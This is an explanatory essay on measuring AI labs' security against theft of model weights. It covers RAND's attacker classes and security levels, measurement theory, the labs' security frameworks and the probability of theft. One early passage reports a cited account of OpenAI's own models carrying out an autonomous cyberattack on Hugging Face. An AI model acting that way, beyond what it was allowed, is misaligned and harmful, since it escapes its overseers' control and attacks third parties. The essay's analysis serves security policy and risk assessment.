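# Can an AI lab's security be expressed as a single percentage?

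## What a security percentage could mean

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic produces them by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Criminals and states would like a copy, and people outside the labs would like to know how well the labs can stop them from getting one. Preferably, the answer would be a single level, grade or percentage that sums up a lab's security posture, which is the overall state of its defences across technology, people, buildings and suppliers.

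RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, singled out the weights from a lab's other secrets because they are the product of all of a model's expensive inputs: data, computing power and research. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or part of one), so the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. Someone who stole the weights would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so the lab has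 at least a chance of noticing someone copying them out.

A stolen copy also runs without the developer's supervision. A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to a thief. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected on its systems in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Nobody had stolen those models, but someone who held the weights of a comparable model could choose the target.

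A lab also cannot take back a stolen copy of its model's weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and a thief can publish as easily as a developer can. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

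Several groups want a simple measure of this risk. Governments have to decide how closely to oversee the labs, and RAND argued that policymakers and developers needed a shared language for how protective measures translate into actual security. RAND proposed a scale of five levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that both labs stood at or just below level 3 in December 2026. Insurers need a probability and a sum of money before they can price a policy. Rival labs want to know whether they are spending more on defence than their competitors, and whether a competitor's carelessness will let a third party obtain state-of-the-art AI.

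Investors have long written disclosures rather than a simple measure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to people other than investors. The public has had to rely on volunteers' scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which has graded labs in percentages.

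Demand for a measure of security predates AI labs, and Pfleeger and Cunningham (2010), in *Why Measuring Security Is Hard*, traced it to a wish for accountability, proof of compliance and some sign that spending on security makes systems more secure. Security staff also have to report to managers who rarely know the field. One response is to convert all the consequences of an attack into a single index, which the survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes as "simple to compare but hard to interpret".

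### Four readings of "90% secure"

Larkfield is an imaginary AI lab. Its chief executive tells a parliamentary committee that the company's model weights are "90% secure". The committee could take this in at least four ways:

- The controls reading: Larkfield has 90% of the required controls in place, a control being a single protective measure such as a locked server room.
- The no-theft reading: there is a 90% chance that nobody steals the weights within a stated period.
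- The test reading: 90% of test attacks on Larkfield fail. A red team, a group with permission to attack the company, carries them out.
- The attacker reading: Larkfield's defences would stop 90% of the attackers who are likely to try.

These measures can give different figures for the same company on the same day. Larkfield, for example, might have 180 of the 200 controls on its list, which is 90%. One of the missing twenty is two-person approval for access to the weights, so an engineer can copy them alone. The red team tries 50 attacks, most of them fake login pages and probes from the internet, and 41 fail, which is 82%. The security staff then list twenty groups likely to make an attempt in the coming year, fourteen criminal gangs and six intelligence services. They expect to stop all of the gangs and none of the services, which is 70%. One of the services has already begun offering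 money to engineers, and a well-informed forecaster might put the chance of a year without theft at 35%. The chief executive's figure of 90% is accurate, but it is the highest of the four.

Conversely, a small lab with half its controls missing might still have a 99% chance of going a year without theft if nobody wants its model.

A security percentage depends heavily on what it is a percentage of. The twenty missing controls could cover visitor badges or engineers' access to the weights, and the percentage would be the same either way. If Larkfield's red team sends out ten more fake login pages and all of them fail, the test score rises from 82% to 85% with no change in the defences. Attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote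 the study. If criminals make up 90% of a lab's likely attackers, the lab can stop 90% of them and still be vulnerable to every intelligence service on the list.

The no-theft reading is a judgement about the future and isn't based on such a count. It needs a stated period, because a 90% chance of avoiding theft for a month is a very different claim from a 90% chance of avoiding it for a decade. This reading is probably also what the committee wanted to know.

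### What a measurement needs

Any of the four readings can be a meaningful measurement if someone specifies its object, its unit, its scale and what would prove it wrong. Security can be measured this way. A safe with a TL-30 rating, for example, withstands thirty minutes of attack with a specified set of tools. The object is the safe, the unit is the minute, and the rating is false if a tester gets in after twenty minutes.

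Computer security has no common unit of measurement comparable to the minute. *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* (Julisch, 2009) lists measures that specialists had proposed, which include times, counts, frequencies, sums of money and percentages. Many of them also lacked a definition. For example, nobody can calculate the "percentage of individuals screened" before deciding what counts as screening.

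The object is less obvious than it looks, too. Julisch, working at IBM, derived a simple equation for the loss that an organisation should expect from attacks:

expected loss = value × expected malice × vulnerability

Value is the worst loss the owner could suffer. Malice, between 0 and 1, is the share of that loss that attackers in the system's environment would tend to inflict. Vulnerability adds up the system's flaws, weighting each by how likely it is to be present, how much access it gives and how easily an attacker can exploit it. Only vulnerability describes the defences. If a foreign government decides it wants Larkfield's weights, the chance of theft rises even though Larkfield has changed nothing. Unlike a controls percentage, a no-theft percentage therefore depends on the lab's enemies as well as the lab. Julisch's assumption that attackers' skill and malice are independent is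 a weakness here, because an intelligence service seeking model weights has plenty of both.

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations record each measure's scope, formula, target, evidence and date. Its example of a sound percentage is that 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees. Anyone can tell what this number counts, and it means the same thing outside the organisation. "90% secure" includes none of the recommended details, so readers can't tell what it counts.

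The type of scale determines which arithmetic is meaningful. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types, of which two matter most for security. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, a mineral ranks higher than those it can scratch, but the scratch test doesn't show that a mineral at 8 is twice as hard as one at 4. A ratio scale has a true zero, so proportions are meaningful, and ten kilograms of flour is twice as much as five. Equal steps alone don't make proportions meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary.

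A five-level security scale is ordinal, so it can't be turned into a percentage. Only the order of the levels carries information, so levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could be renamed 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 without losing anything, but a lab at level 4 would then fall from 80% of the top mark to 20%. Schroeder and colleagues go further and don't consider a ranking a measurement at all, because the 3 in "level 3" stands for a set of qualities. Stevens was less strict, accepting that averaging ranks often gives useful results but warning that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject Stevens's typology as a guide to data analysis, but the renaming problem does not depend on it.

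A property ranked on an ordinal scale can sometimes also be measured on a ratio scale. Other tests of hardness, such as the Vickers test, put minerals on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Nobody has found an equivalent for security, which is easy to miss because some of the inputs are ratio quantities. Larkfield's 180 controls are twice as many as 90, but it does not follow that Larkfield is twice as secure as a lab with 90.

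A security percentage also needs a way to be proved wrong, which is difficult for claims about security. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that people can observe insecurity but never security. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but years without one prove little, since the system may have a flaw that the right attacker hasn't yet found. Warnings are hard to refute for the same reason. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it, because the claim sets no date.

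Stating a period makes the no-theft reading easier to check, but it is still hard to disprove. If Larkfield claims a 90% chance of no theft this year and a theft follows, the company can reply that one-in-ten events happen. Only a long run of such forecasts would expose a bad forecaster. The controls reading is much easier to disprove, since an inspector can find a listed control missing, but it doesn't directly measure the chance of theft, which is what outsiders care about.

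Many specialists have concluded from difficulties like these that nobody can quantify security. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) accepts much of their argument, but argues that people still have to make decisions, and that acceptable but imperfect metrics are better for this than none. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests handling the imperfection by treating security claims as scientists treat theories, revising them whenever a counterexample turns up.

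### Why security differs from reliability

Engineers can sensibly express the reliability of disk drives and aircraft engines as a percentage because breakdowns happen regardless of how much harm they would do. With enough drives and enough hours, past failures are a good guide to future ones. Past thefts are a less reliable guide because thieves choose where to strike.

The same defences can stop different shares of thieves, depending on how the thieves choose a route. If Larkfield has closed nine of its ten attack vectors (distinct routes to the weights), 90% of thieves who pick a route at random will fail. A thief who first spends a week looking around will take the tenth route and succeed. If half of all thieves look first, Larkfield stops 45% of them, and if all of them do, it stops none.

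Security textbooks tend to assume the worst of these cases. Herley quotes one textbook's principle that "an intruder must be expected to use any available means of penetration," but doubts that it describes the world accurately, since not everything that can happen does. Many open routes go unused because no attacker finds them, or because the attackers who could use them have easier targets elsewhere. This is much less reassuring for a lab whose weights an intelligence service has decided to get than for a corner shop's website, because an intelligence service has the resources to keep looking.

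Attackers also adapt to what the defender does. Removing the cause of an engine failure makes the engine more reliable from then on, but when Larkfield closes the tenth route, the thief can bribe someone at a supplier, or buy the same network equipment that Larkfield uses and search it at leisure for a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender doesn't know about and so hasn't repaired. The record of past attacks becomes less useful as thieves drop the methods that failed. Incident counts also vary with what attackers do. Julisch gives the example of virus alerts, which rise and fall with attackers' activity even when the system stays the same. A month with few alerts at Larkfield could mean that the gangs have given up, or that an intruder has found a way in that sets off no alarm.

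## Levels defined by the attacker a lab can stop

Attackers differ so much in skill and money that the odds of stopping "an attacker" mean little without specifying which one. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, therefore sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and estimates what each class could do. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attacker it can probably stop. A lab at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. A lab's level thus shows the strongest class of attacker it can probably stop, whereas the attacker reading of "90% secure" gives the share of attackers it stops.

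Much of the evidence came from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and six were government specialists in information security.

### Routes and attackers

RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or exploiting an unpatched software flaw. Others are more exotic, such as picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions, getting a spy hired or breaking in with guns. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers without accessing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate the capabilities of its Claude models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

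The researchers listed an attack vector if they had evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. Without such evidence, they accepted testimony from several experts about secret cases, or the judgement of most experts who commented on the vector that it was new but likely. The list probably understates what attackers can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the researchers assumed that states also have methods unknown to security experts.

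The five classes describe operations, not organisations. The figures in the table are rough upper limits for each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider |
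| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of a leading state's few top priorities |

The same intelligence agency can fall into either of two classes, depending on how much effort it puts into an operation. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations anywhere are run at the OC5 level. A lab that wants to know which class it faces therefore has to guess which foreign governments want its model and how badly they want it.

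The budgets also understate what states can do. OC4 and OC5 operations have legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which criminals can't buy. States also reuse their tools. Buying or developing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less.

OC3 is an awkward class because it groups criminal gangs with insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. The insider has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

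### The table of odds

The researchers next estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each vector, which makes 190 estimates in all. They used scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20%, 2 for 20–40%, 3 for 40–60%, 4 for 60–80% and 5 for more than 80%. These are nine of the 38 rows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
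| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

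Across the full table, OC5 gets a 5 on twenty vectors, OC4 on nine, OC3 on two, and the two weakest classes on none.

These estimates are narrower than the probabilities an outsider would want. RAND asked its experts to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, which are little more than what comes with modern software and cloud services. RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remained. The 4 for bribery by an OC4 operation therefore doesn't mean that such an operation has a 60–80% chance of stealing Larkfield's weights. Larkfield may have better defences than the average company, and the bribed employee may help with only the first of several steps. But the agency can also try other vectors, so the next step in estimating the chance of theft is to combine them.

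Each score also describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that vector. One score in the OC3 column might describe an insider and the next a gang, so perhaps no real OC3 attacker has all the abilities in the column.

RAND first asked experts for their own estimates of the scores. In later rounds it showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally it held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND called a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND overruled experts only when known cases contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried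 it out.

This is a sensible way to pool scarce knowledge, but it can make agreement look stronger than it is. An expert who sees a tentative 3 may accept it even if they would have guessed 2 or 4 on their own. RAND reported that opinions varied little on digital attacks and a great deal on physical attacks, suppliers and human spies. Opinions also converged much more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. The scores don't show these differences, so a 5 in the OC5 column looks as firm as a 5 in the OC3 column.

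### From odds to levels

To turn the table into levels, the researchers assigned each control to the lowest level at which it became necessary. A level needs a defence against a vector if the matching class of attacker scores above 1 on it. Defences against bribery therefore begin at SL3, those against planted employees at SL4, and those against military takeover at SL5. Eight vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for OC4, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

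The rule treats a score of 1 as "infeasible", although a 1 can mean that an attacker has a nearly one in five chance of success. That might be tolerable with a single attacker, but if ten attackers each had an independent 20% chance, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule doesn't account for how many attackers are likely to try.

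The researchers used the rule as a starting point, then revised the lists of controls with the experts. For example, they added redundancy so that one failure wouldn't expose the weights. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

Each level is defined both by an outcome, such as stopping OC3 attackers, and by a benchmark, a list of controls that RAND estimated to be the minimum for achieving that outcome. A lab that describes itself as "at SL3" could mean either. It might have every control on the list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, or it might lack some of the controls and reliably stop gangs by other means. RAND offered the benchmarks as a rough guide, not as a standard for compliance.

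The link between controls and outcomes is best established at the lowest levels. Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough to stop every attacker, which would mean that a lab with those controls already has SL5 security. Others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would mean that SL5 security is impossible.

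RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and suggested that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. Later work on an SL5 standard has tried to specify the controls that level requires.

### The probability inside "likely"

RAND's definitions of the levels describe likelihood but give no numbers. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL3 system "can likely thwart" gangs and insiders. SL2 and SL4 systems can likely thwart "most" operations in the class each level covers. The wording is weaker still for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

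"Likely" is a vague word for a measurement. The reporting standard for US intelligence analysts defines it as 55–80%, but RAND didn't adopt this range or any other. "Most" is even vaguer, since it can mean anything from 51% to 99%.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose Larkfield is at SL4 and a foreign agency makes five OC4 attempts on it in a year. If Larkfield has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, it has a 77% chance of stopping all five. If it has an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, its chance of stopping all five is 33%. Both cases fit the definition of SL4, so a committee that learned only the level couldn't tell which one applied.

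"Plausibly" is weaker than "likely" because it describes the claim, not the outcome. If OC5 attackers stole an SL5 lab's weights, the lab could still say that its claim had been plausible at the time. This is probably an honest way to describe a level nobody has reached, but it makes a lab's claim to SL5 almost impossible to disprove.

### Why level 3 of 5 is not 60%

Reviewers have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The levels are ordinal, so 3 out of 5 can't be read as 60%. The steps between levels are uneven, as the budgets of the attackers behind them show. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

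SL3 would score 0.1% if levels were scored by the attacker's budget, because an OC3 operation has a thousandth of the money of an OC5 operation. It would score 1% if they were scored by staff. If each tenfold increase in budget counted equally, SL3 would score 50%, because OC3 would be exactly halfway between OC1 and OC5. All three figures are calculated from the same table, which gives no reason to prefer one over another. None of them is the chance that the weights are safe, since that also depends on who wants them.

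Averaging across different kinds of defence fails for a related reason. RAND stressed that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another. If Larkfield's software defences are good enough for SL4 but its protection against insiders is only good enough for SL2, it isn't at SL3, because a disgruntled researcher can bypass the software defences. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, but warned that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

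A lab can have different security levels for different assets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker classes to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which a competitor might want as much as the weights. It identifies 44 attack vectors, including casual conversations and conference talks, and defines a separate set of levels. In its example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Averaging the two to level 3 would understate the company's goal for its weights and overstate its goal for its know-how.

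### An older scale that adds up points

The Common Criteria is an international standard that governments have used since the late 1990s to certify products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators look for attacks that work on the product and give each one points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attacker needs. The total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires.

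Suppose an evaluator breaks into a smart card. Under version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual, the attack gets 4 points for taking up to a month, 6 for needing an expert, 3 for restricted design information, 4 for moderately difficult access to the card and 4 for specialised equipment. That makes 21 points, and a score of 20 to 24 means the attack requires "high" attack potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack, the card counts as resistant to attackers of "moderate" potential, the grade below. To count as resistant to "high" attackers, it would have to withstand every attack scoring under 25.

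This point system has two advantages over RAND's scale. The points rate an attack that someone has worked out against a particular product, while RAND's scores describe an average company. A second evaluator can also check the points item by item. But the points are conventions, so a 20-point attack isn't twice as hard as a 10-point one, and the result, as with RAND's scale, is one of a few ordered grades.

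The scale also can't separate the strongest attackers, which is where an AI lab needs it most. Its longest time category, "more than six months", gets 19 points, and a team of experts in several fields gets 8, for a total of 27 before counting knowledge, access or equipment. An OC4 operation, which is routine work for an agency, and an OC5 operation, which is a billion-dollar campaign, could both reach that total. The method also suits a smart card, which an evaluator can test on a bench, better than a company with thousands of employees and suppliers.

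### Which attackers the labs say they can stop

Anthropic has gone furthest in naming the attackers it does and doesn't expect to stop. Older summaries describe its policy as a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security standards for more dangerous models. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included an ASL-3 Security Standard that aimed for a high degree of protection against most attackers, including state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. Its scope excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attacks using zero-days.

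In May 2025, Anthropic widened the policy's exclusions. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. That month Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, and described the aim as protecting the weights against "non-state threat actors".

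A lab could meet ASL-3 in full and not be at SL3, though the shared numeral makes the two easy to confuse. RAND's OC3 includes insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, and ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders of this kind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, no longer follows this ladder. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the industry recommendations, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, and Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. For models that automate research, the company plans ambitious research projects on security against the world's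 best-resourced attackers, but it doesn't name a security level that it will reach.

Even the SL4 recommendation depends on which attackers a lab faces. Labs would calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and companies inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. A treaty could therefore lower the level of security a lab needs.

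Anthropic now publishes risk reports every few months, and the contents list of the February 2026 report still sorted its protections under the headings ASL-2 and ASL-3. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking is not one of the policy's four threat models and has no formal rating or threshold, although it drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. Anthropic's policy ties the security of a model to the harm a thief could do with it, so if hacking has no threshold, a model's skill at hacking doesn't by itself require the company to stop a stronger class of thief.

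The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* use RAND's scale. They recommend security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations, so the mention of SL4 doesn't mean that Google DeepMind has reached it.

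OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires a "High" standard of security for models with "High" capability. It describes the standard mainly by types of control, such as access management and layered defences, and doesn't match it to one of RAND's attacker classes. An outsider can ask whether OpenAI has these controls, but can't tell from the framework which attackers the company expects to stop.

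None of the three companies' frameworks gives a probability. Anthropic's exclusions still make its security level more useful, because readers can see which thefts would not contradict the company's claim. For example, if a foreign intelligence service recruited a senior engineer and stole the weights, that would not mean Anthropic had failed its ASL-3 standard.

### When AI changes what an attacker can do

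RAND defined its classes by people, time and money, assuming that these determine what an attacker can do, but AI weakens that connection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes a hacktivist working with stolen access keys, several individuals out for money and a state espionage operator. Each ran a campaign against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. The report also covers an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Reuters reported that humans often supervised while the AI carried out large parts of the attack.

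The hacktivist belongs in OC1 or OC2 by headcount and budget, but in at least OC3 by results. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found a similar problem in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* when they mapped a year of Anthropic's cases onto a standard database of attack techniques. The patterns they found challenged the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk it poses.

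RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. It didn't mark the general search for zero-days, where it gave a lone professional a 20–40% chance of success and an OC3 gang 60–80%. A group of students producing exploits suggests that the gap between those chances has narrowed, and perhaps closed.

It is harder to judge how much AI strengthens attackers. Anthropic's evidence covers only attackers it caught using its own models, so it can't show how common they are. Campaigns against many victims also tend to succeed against the weakest ones, so they are good evidence about the average company in RAND's table but much poorer evidence about a lab that has spent heavily on defence. AI also replaces only some of a state's resources. A hacktivist with an excellent model still can't tap a telephone network,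 offer an engineer legal protection or spend years getting an agent hired. On the digital vectors, it seems reasonable to move a lone hacker with a capable model from OC2 to OC3. The case for OC4 is weak, since so much of that class's strength lies outside those vectors.

States are also using AI, so the upper classes of attacker are becoming more capable too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. If every class becomes more capable, the levels stay in the same order, but the controls that were sufficient for each level may no longer be enough.

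A level needs a date. SL3 still means stopping ten professionals with $1 million and several months, but those ten can now do more. Larkfield could have met the SL3 benchmark in 2024, kept every control working and still have dropped below SL3 since, unless its own staff used AI to find and fix the vulnerabilities first.

The ASL-3 exclusions have a similar problem. They include non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attacks with zero-days. Anthropic counted about ten such groups in 2025. A lone hacker with a strong enough model might be able to develop the same kind of attack without those resources. If the exclusion depends on resources, Anthropic has to stop that hacker, and ASL-3 has become much harder to meet even though its wording hasn't changed. If it depends on ability, ASL-3 may now exclude far more than ten attackers.

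## The probability that the weights are stolen

RAND's levels depend on the word "likely", which RAND didn't quantify. A probability of theft would provide a number, as long as it states who is attacking, how much effort they put in and how long they have. Nobody can check the claim that Larkfield has "a 15% chance of theft", because it leaves out all three. A more definite claim would be that a gang with $1 million has a 15% chance of stealing Larkfield's weights within a year of starting to try.

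Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, offered a definition of this kind in a late 2024 comment on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* Greenblatt argued that labs would want "state-proof" security once AI made their research ten times faster, meaning that even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights in two years. This is roughly SL5 with a number in place of RAND's "plausibly". If the risk is the same in both years, the definition allows a 5–11% chance of theft per year.

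The commenter jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no lab would get even 80% protection for two years. In jbash's view, RAND's measures would not achieve it and did not address many standard spying techniques. jbash also thought labs would never adopt the measures, because isolating the network and vetting every supplier would nearly shut them down. Clients had often told jbash that they wouldn't do what their security goal required, then installed something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent.

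Part of this disagreement was about the attacker. jbash had taken "top priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, as important as its own survival, while Greenblatt meant one of the year's three most prioritised cyberattacks. After Greenblatt explained this, jbash still thought two years was too much to expect for a file that is in use. Neither offered data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, which is consistent with both views.

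Greenblatt's figure also assumes that the Chinese effort takes place. If there is a 10% chance of such an effort in the next two years, the overall chance of theft from this source is only 1–2%. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, similarly proposed measuring how well a system resists a given amount of effort, and studying separately how much effort attackers spend over time. An insurer needs the overall chance of theft, which depends on both, but a regulator who wants to know whether Larkfield has done its job should ask about resistance.

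### Adding up the routes

Suppose Larkfield's security staff list ten attack vectors and decide that a particular attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding with each one in a year. If the vectors are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%. The chance of theft is therefore 18%. Over three years at the same rate, it rises to 45%.

Now suppose that all ten vectors depend on one weakness. For example, each might be certain to work if the attacker takes over a particular administrator's account, and impossible otherwise. If the attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the account, the chance of theft is also 2%, because the ten vectors all work or fail together. The staff's ten estimates are the same as in the previous case.

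| How the ten vectors are related | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| No two would ever succeed in the same year | 20% |
| Independent | 18% |
| All depend on one weakness | 2% |

If each of ten vectors has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 2% and 20%, depending on how often they would succeed together. That range is too wide for most decisions, and more careful estimates for the individual vectors wouldn't narrow it. For that, the staff would have to find out which accounts, software and people the vectors have in common.

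The chance of theft over several years also depends on whether the risk in each year is independent. If the attacker has an independent 2% chance of taking over the account each year, the chance of theft over three years is about 6%. But the 2% might instead be the staff's estimate of the chance that the account has a permanent flaw, which the attacker would find in the first year if it existed. In that case, the chance of theft over three years is still 2%.

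Dependence between routes makes theft less likely, but dependence between layers of defence makes it more likely, because the attacker has to get through every layer. If Larkfield has four layers and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all four is 0.16%, or one in 625. If the same administrator's account opens every layer, the chance is 20%, which is 125 times as high. An analyst who assumes independence throughout will therefore overstate the danger from having many routes and understate the danger from layers that share a weakness. The second mistake is usually worse, because it makes a lab look far safer than it is.

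### Experiments on attackers' effort

To estimate the 2%, we could count breaches per hour, as engineers count machine failures, but hours are a poor unit for attacks. A system can run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it. Attackers can practise on their own copy of the software, so they may spend few hours on the real system. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggested replacing time with the attacker's effort, which would include money, time, skill and experience.

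Their central quantity is a curve:

R(e) = P(E > e)

E is the effort that the next breach will take, and R(e) is the chance that the system withstands an effort of e. Larkfield's curve might show a 95% chance of withstanding a $1 million operation, 70% for $10 million and 10% for $1 billion. A parliamentary committee would learn much more from these three numbers than from "90% secure".

Nobody knows how to put a bribe, a month of programming and twenty years of experience on one scale. Littlewood and colleagues saw other problems too. Attackers learn from failure. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success has fewer left to try, and could sell the list of failures to another attacker. Attackers also invent attacks that nobody had imagined, so a tester can't draw a fair sample from all possible attacks. And the owner and the attacker will reasonably give different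 probabilities, because only the owner knows the system and only the attacker knows the plans.

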